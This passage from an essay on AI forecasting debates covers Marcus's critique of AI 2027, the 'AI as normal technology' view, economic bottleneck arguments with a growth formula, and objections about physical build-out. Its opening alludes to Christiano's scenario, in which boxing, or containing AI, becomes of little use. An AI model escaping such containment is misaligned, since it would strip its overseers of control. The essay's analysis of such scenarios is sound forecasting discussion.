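Missing background knowledge doesn't explain this well, because the reader knew the scenario but had never worked out its consequences. This is closer to a reasoning failure, though the reader had not been misled by a tempting wrong answer, as people are with the lily pond, or dismissed Christiano's view as absurd. Someone who gives Christiano's scenario a 40% chance should give at least a 40% chance to a future in which boxing is little use, but they can't do this if they haven't thought of that consequence.

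Arthur C. Clarke did much the same when he called ultra-intelligent machines probable by 2001 and then described a 2001 without them. Writing the story year by year might have helped him, because he would have reached a year in which the machines existed and had to decide what they did. A lecture on the evidence for such machines would not have helped, since he already thought they were probable.

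Critics and believers can both have this difficulty with the other side's views. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, found it strange that many people became interested in their sceptical view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. Their argument was about how slowly society takes up new technology, so the quality of one model was little reason to accept or reject the argument.

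### Marcus on vividness

Gary Marcus read part of *AI 2027* in draft and calls it very effective as fiction. His *The “AI 2027” Scenario* argues that it uses storytelling where it should use evidence. He compares it to the Linda problem, in which an appealing detail makes people commit the conjunction error. He also complains that the team never explains how anyone would build the story's five increasingly capable AI systems. Where a reader might expect a technical explanation, the scene sometimes moves to the president and his advisers.

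Marcus supposes that the darker ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

This number depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If AI becomes excellent at AI research, several of the later steps become much more likely. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%, which is still low but not low enough to justify ignoring the scenario.

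Kokotajlo agrees that a complete story is much less likely to come true than a single prediction, but he thinks stories are useful for other reasons. People who argue about a "fast" or "slow" rise of AI may mean different things by those words, which they can see by comparing stories. A writer may also lower an estimate after finding a gap in the plot that he can't fill.

Marcus may be right that vivid scenes persuade readers more than they should, as the experiments on imagination suggest, but there is little evidence that this happened with *AI 2027*. In Field's small experiment, a vivid text by Aschenbrenner had about the same effect on readers as a dull one. In the months after publication, the *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later, even though it had spent longer imagining the story than anyone else.

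Marcus also made his own predictions. He seriously doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, as it is in the story. He was at least partly right, since AI helped a lot with programming by then but less with the rest of research, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. But he thought it far more likely that such systems would remain demonstrations, still being debugged, for years. METR's estimate for October 2026 is strong evidence against that.

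### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to turn the methods into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much, with each step moving at its own pace.

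In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, partly because newer methods are harder to check. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't safely learn from millions of crashes. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

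AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in a study it cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. People can use a chatbot much as they would an assistant, so they need little training or new equipment. AI Futures Project also notes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI could learn from as little experience as a person does, safety rules would slow it down much less.

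The most important part of the reply is that AI companies can adopt AI quickly, because they have few regulations to satisfy, know how to use it, and can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. AI could therefore speed up AI research even if hospitals and courts take twenty years to adopt it.

So far, both sides seem to be right about different parts of the economy. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has adopted AI quickly and that its research has sped up a lot. AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but *AI 2027* also puts the largest effects later.

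Narayanan thinks people read too much into the automation of research tasks. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need software engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether their customers are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task, and he expects those parts to limit how fast the whole job gets done. This is a good reason not to equate more code with more progress. However, METR tried to measure progress in AI capabilities, not just the amount of work done, and still found that the pace had roughly doubled.

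In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI improving itself. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to improve itself, although they describe this as continuous but extremely fast growth. Even if it happens, Narayanan doesn't think any event in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

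In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and said that people and organisations would limit how fast it changes society. They can evidently imagine AI that changes the world. They have also debated Kokotajlo and Lifland in public and written an article with them about where they agree, so they have almost certainly heard the case for rapid change.

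### Economic bottlenecks

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, collected economic and technical objections in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They set a demanding standard for "transformative", asking whether AI could push annual growth in income per person far above 3%. The world's leading economy has never exceeded about that rate for long, even with electricity and computers.

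Their main argument is that the hardest tasks limit growth. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double, because people can't live in essays. The calculation is simple if people always want the two in the same proportion. Let *a* be the share of all work that AI speeds up and *k* the factor by which it does so. Output is then multiplied by

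1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 100, this is 1.98. If AI sped up 90% of the work a hundredfold, output would rise about ninefold. Even infinitely fast AI could raise it only tenfold, because people would still be doing the other 10% at their old speed. The same limit applies to research, where somebody may still have to run an experiment after AI has read all the papers.

Several of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts now look wrong or much weaker. They quoted an estimate that another tenfold increase in computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was "not practical". Companies have since built giant data centres, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted in early 2026 that any company had trained a model with much more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Ramani and Wang warned that good text for training might run out by 2026, but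 developers found they could also improve models by training them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They also thought it telling that OpenAI was in no hurry to train GPT-5, which came out two years later.

They were right that hospitals would still need radiologists. They also cited a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars, in which all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. Driverless cars have since reached some cities, but Marcus counted only about ten such cities in 2025. Their main prediction, that economic growth would not accelerate easily, has held so far.

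Many readers replied to Ramani and Wang that AI would automate AI research and then solve the other problems. The two called this "a narrow path to tread", since most of the obstacles they describe also apply to AI research. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, says in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) that METR's findings rule out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view he has seen economists defend. AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He adds that such a shortage may still slow research later, a version of the view he always found more plausible. The question is still open because, under the formula, the doubling is as compatible with a limit of three times the old speed as with a limit of a hundred times.

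Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that METR's findings led many people to reconsider when advanced AI will arrive, while many others remained sceptical. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that AI was becoming useful only as fast as sceptics expected, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Kokotajlo thinks that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are mistaking an unfamiliar number for an impossible one. He told Collier that growth was once much slower than it is now, so it could speed up again, and that grass and rabbits can reproduce in weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, someone who predicted that no industrial revolution was about to happen would have been right. Both argue from base rates that don't include an economy with AI workers.

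### The missing physical steps

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho complain that believers in transformative AI can also fail to imagine things. They quote Ajeya Cotra's prediction that within a year or two of taking over research, AI will probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Others expect Dyson spheres, collections of solar panels that surround a star and capture most of its energy.

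Denain and Ho accept that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. They object to the further assumption that enough brilliant workers could build almost anything within a few years. A nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, and a Dyson sphere is presumably much harder than either. Believers have thought a lot about the workers but very little about the difficulty of the projects, and almost nobody has tried to work out how much harder one is than another.

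Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gives the critics some support. He was right about much of the software but overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and how much AI would help. He rejects the idea that believers generally expect too much of the physical world, and points out that he predicted robots would not be everywhere and there would be no driverless cars. One wrong prediction about factories is weak evidence about projects in space, but nobody has better evidence yet.

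Denain and Ho mention that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast. But flies grow from food that is already there, using machinery that evolution took billions of years to produce, so their growth doesn't settle whether robots and solar panels could do something similar. That depends on how the robots and panels are designed.

Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimate how long the work would take. Engineers have sometimes done this well without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel, but not gunpowder, could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these cases because they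 were successes.

Denain and Ho argue that forecasters don't need to predict what a superintelligence would do, which a believer might say is impossible. Forecasters can instead ask what a billion AI systems would achieve if each were only as good as the best human experts. If such systems could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, believers would have to say which further ability would make it possible.

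The only public example they know of is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that it could double in size within weeks. If his design is sound, working through the physical steps can make very fast change look more plausible rather than less.
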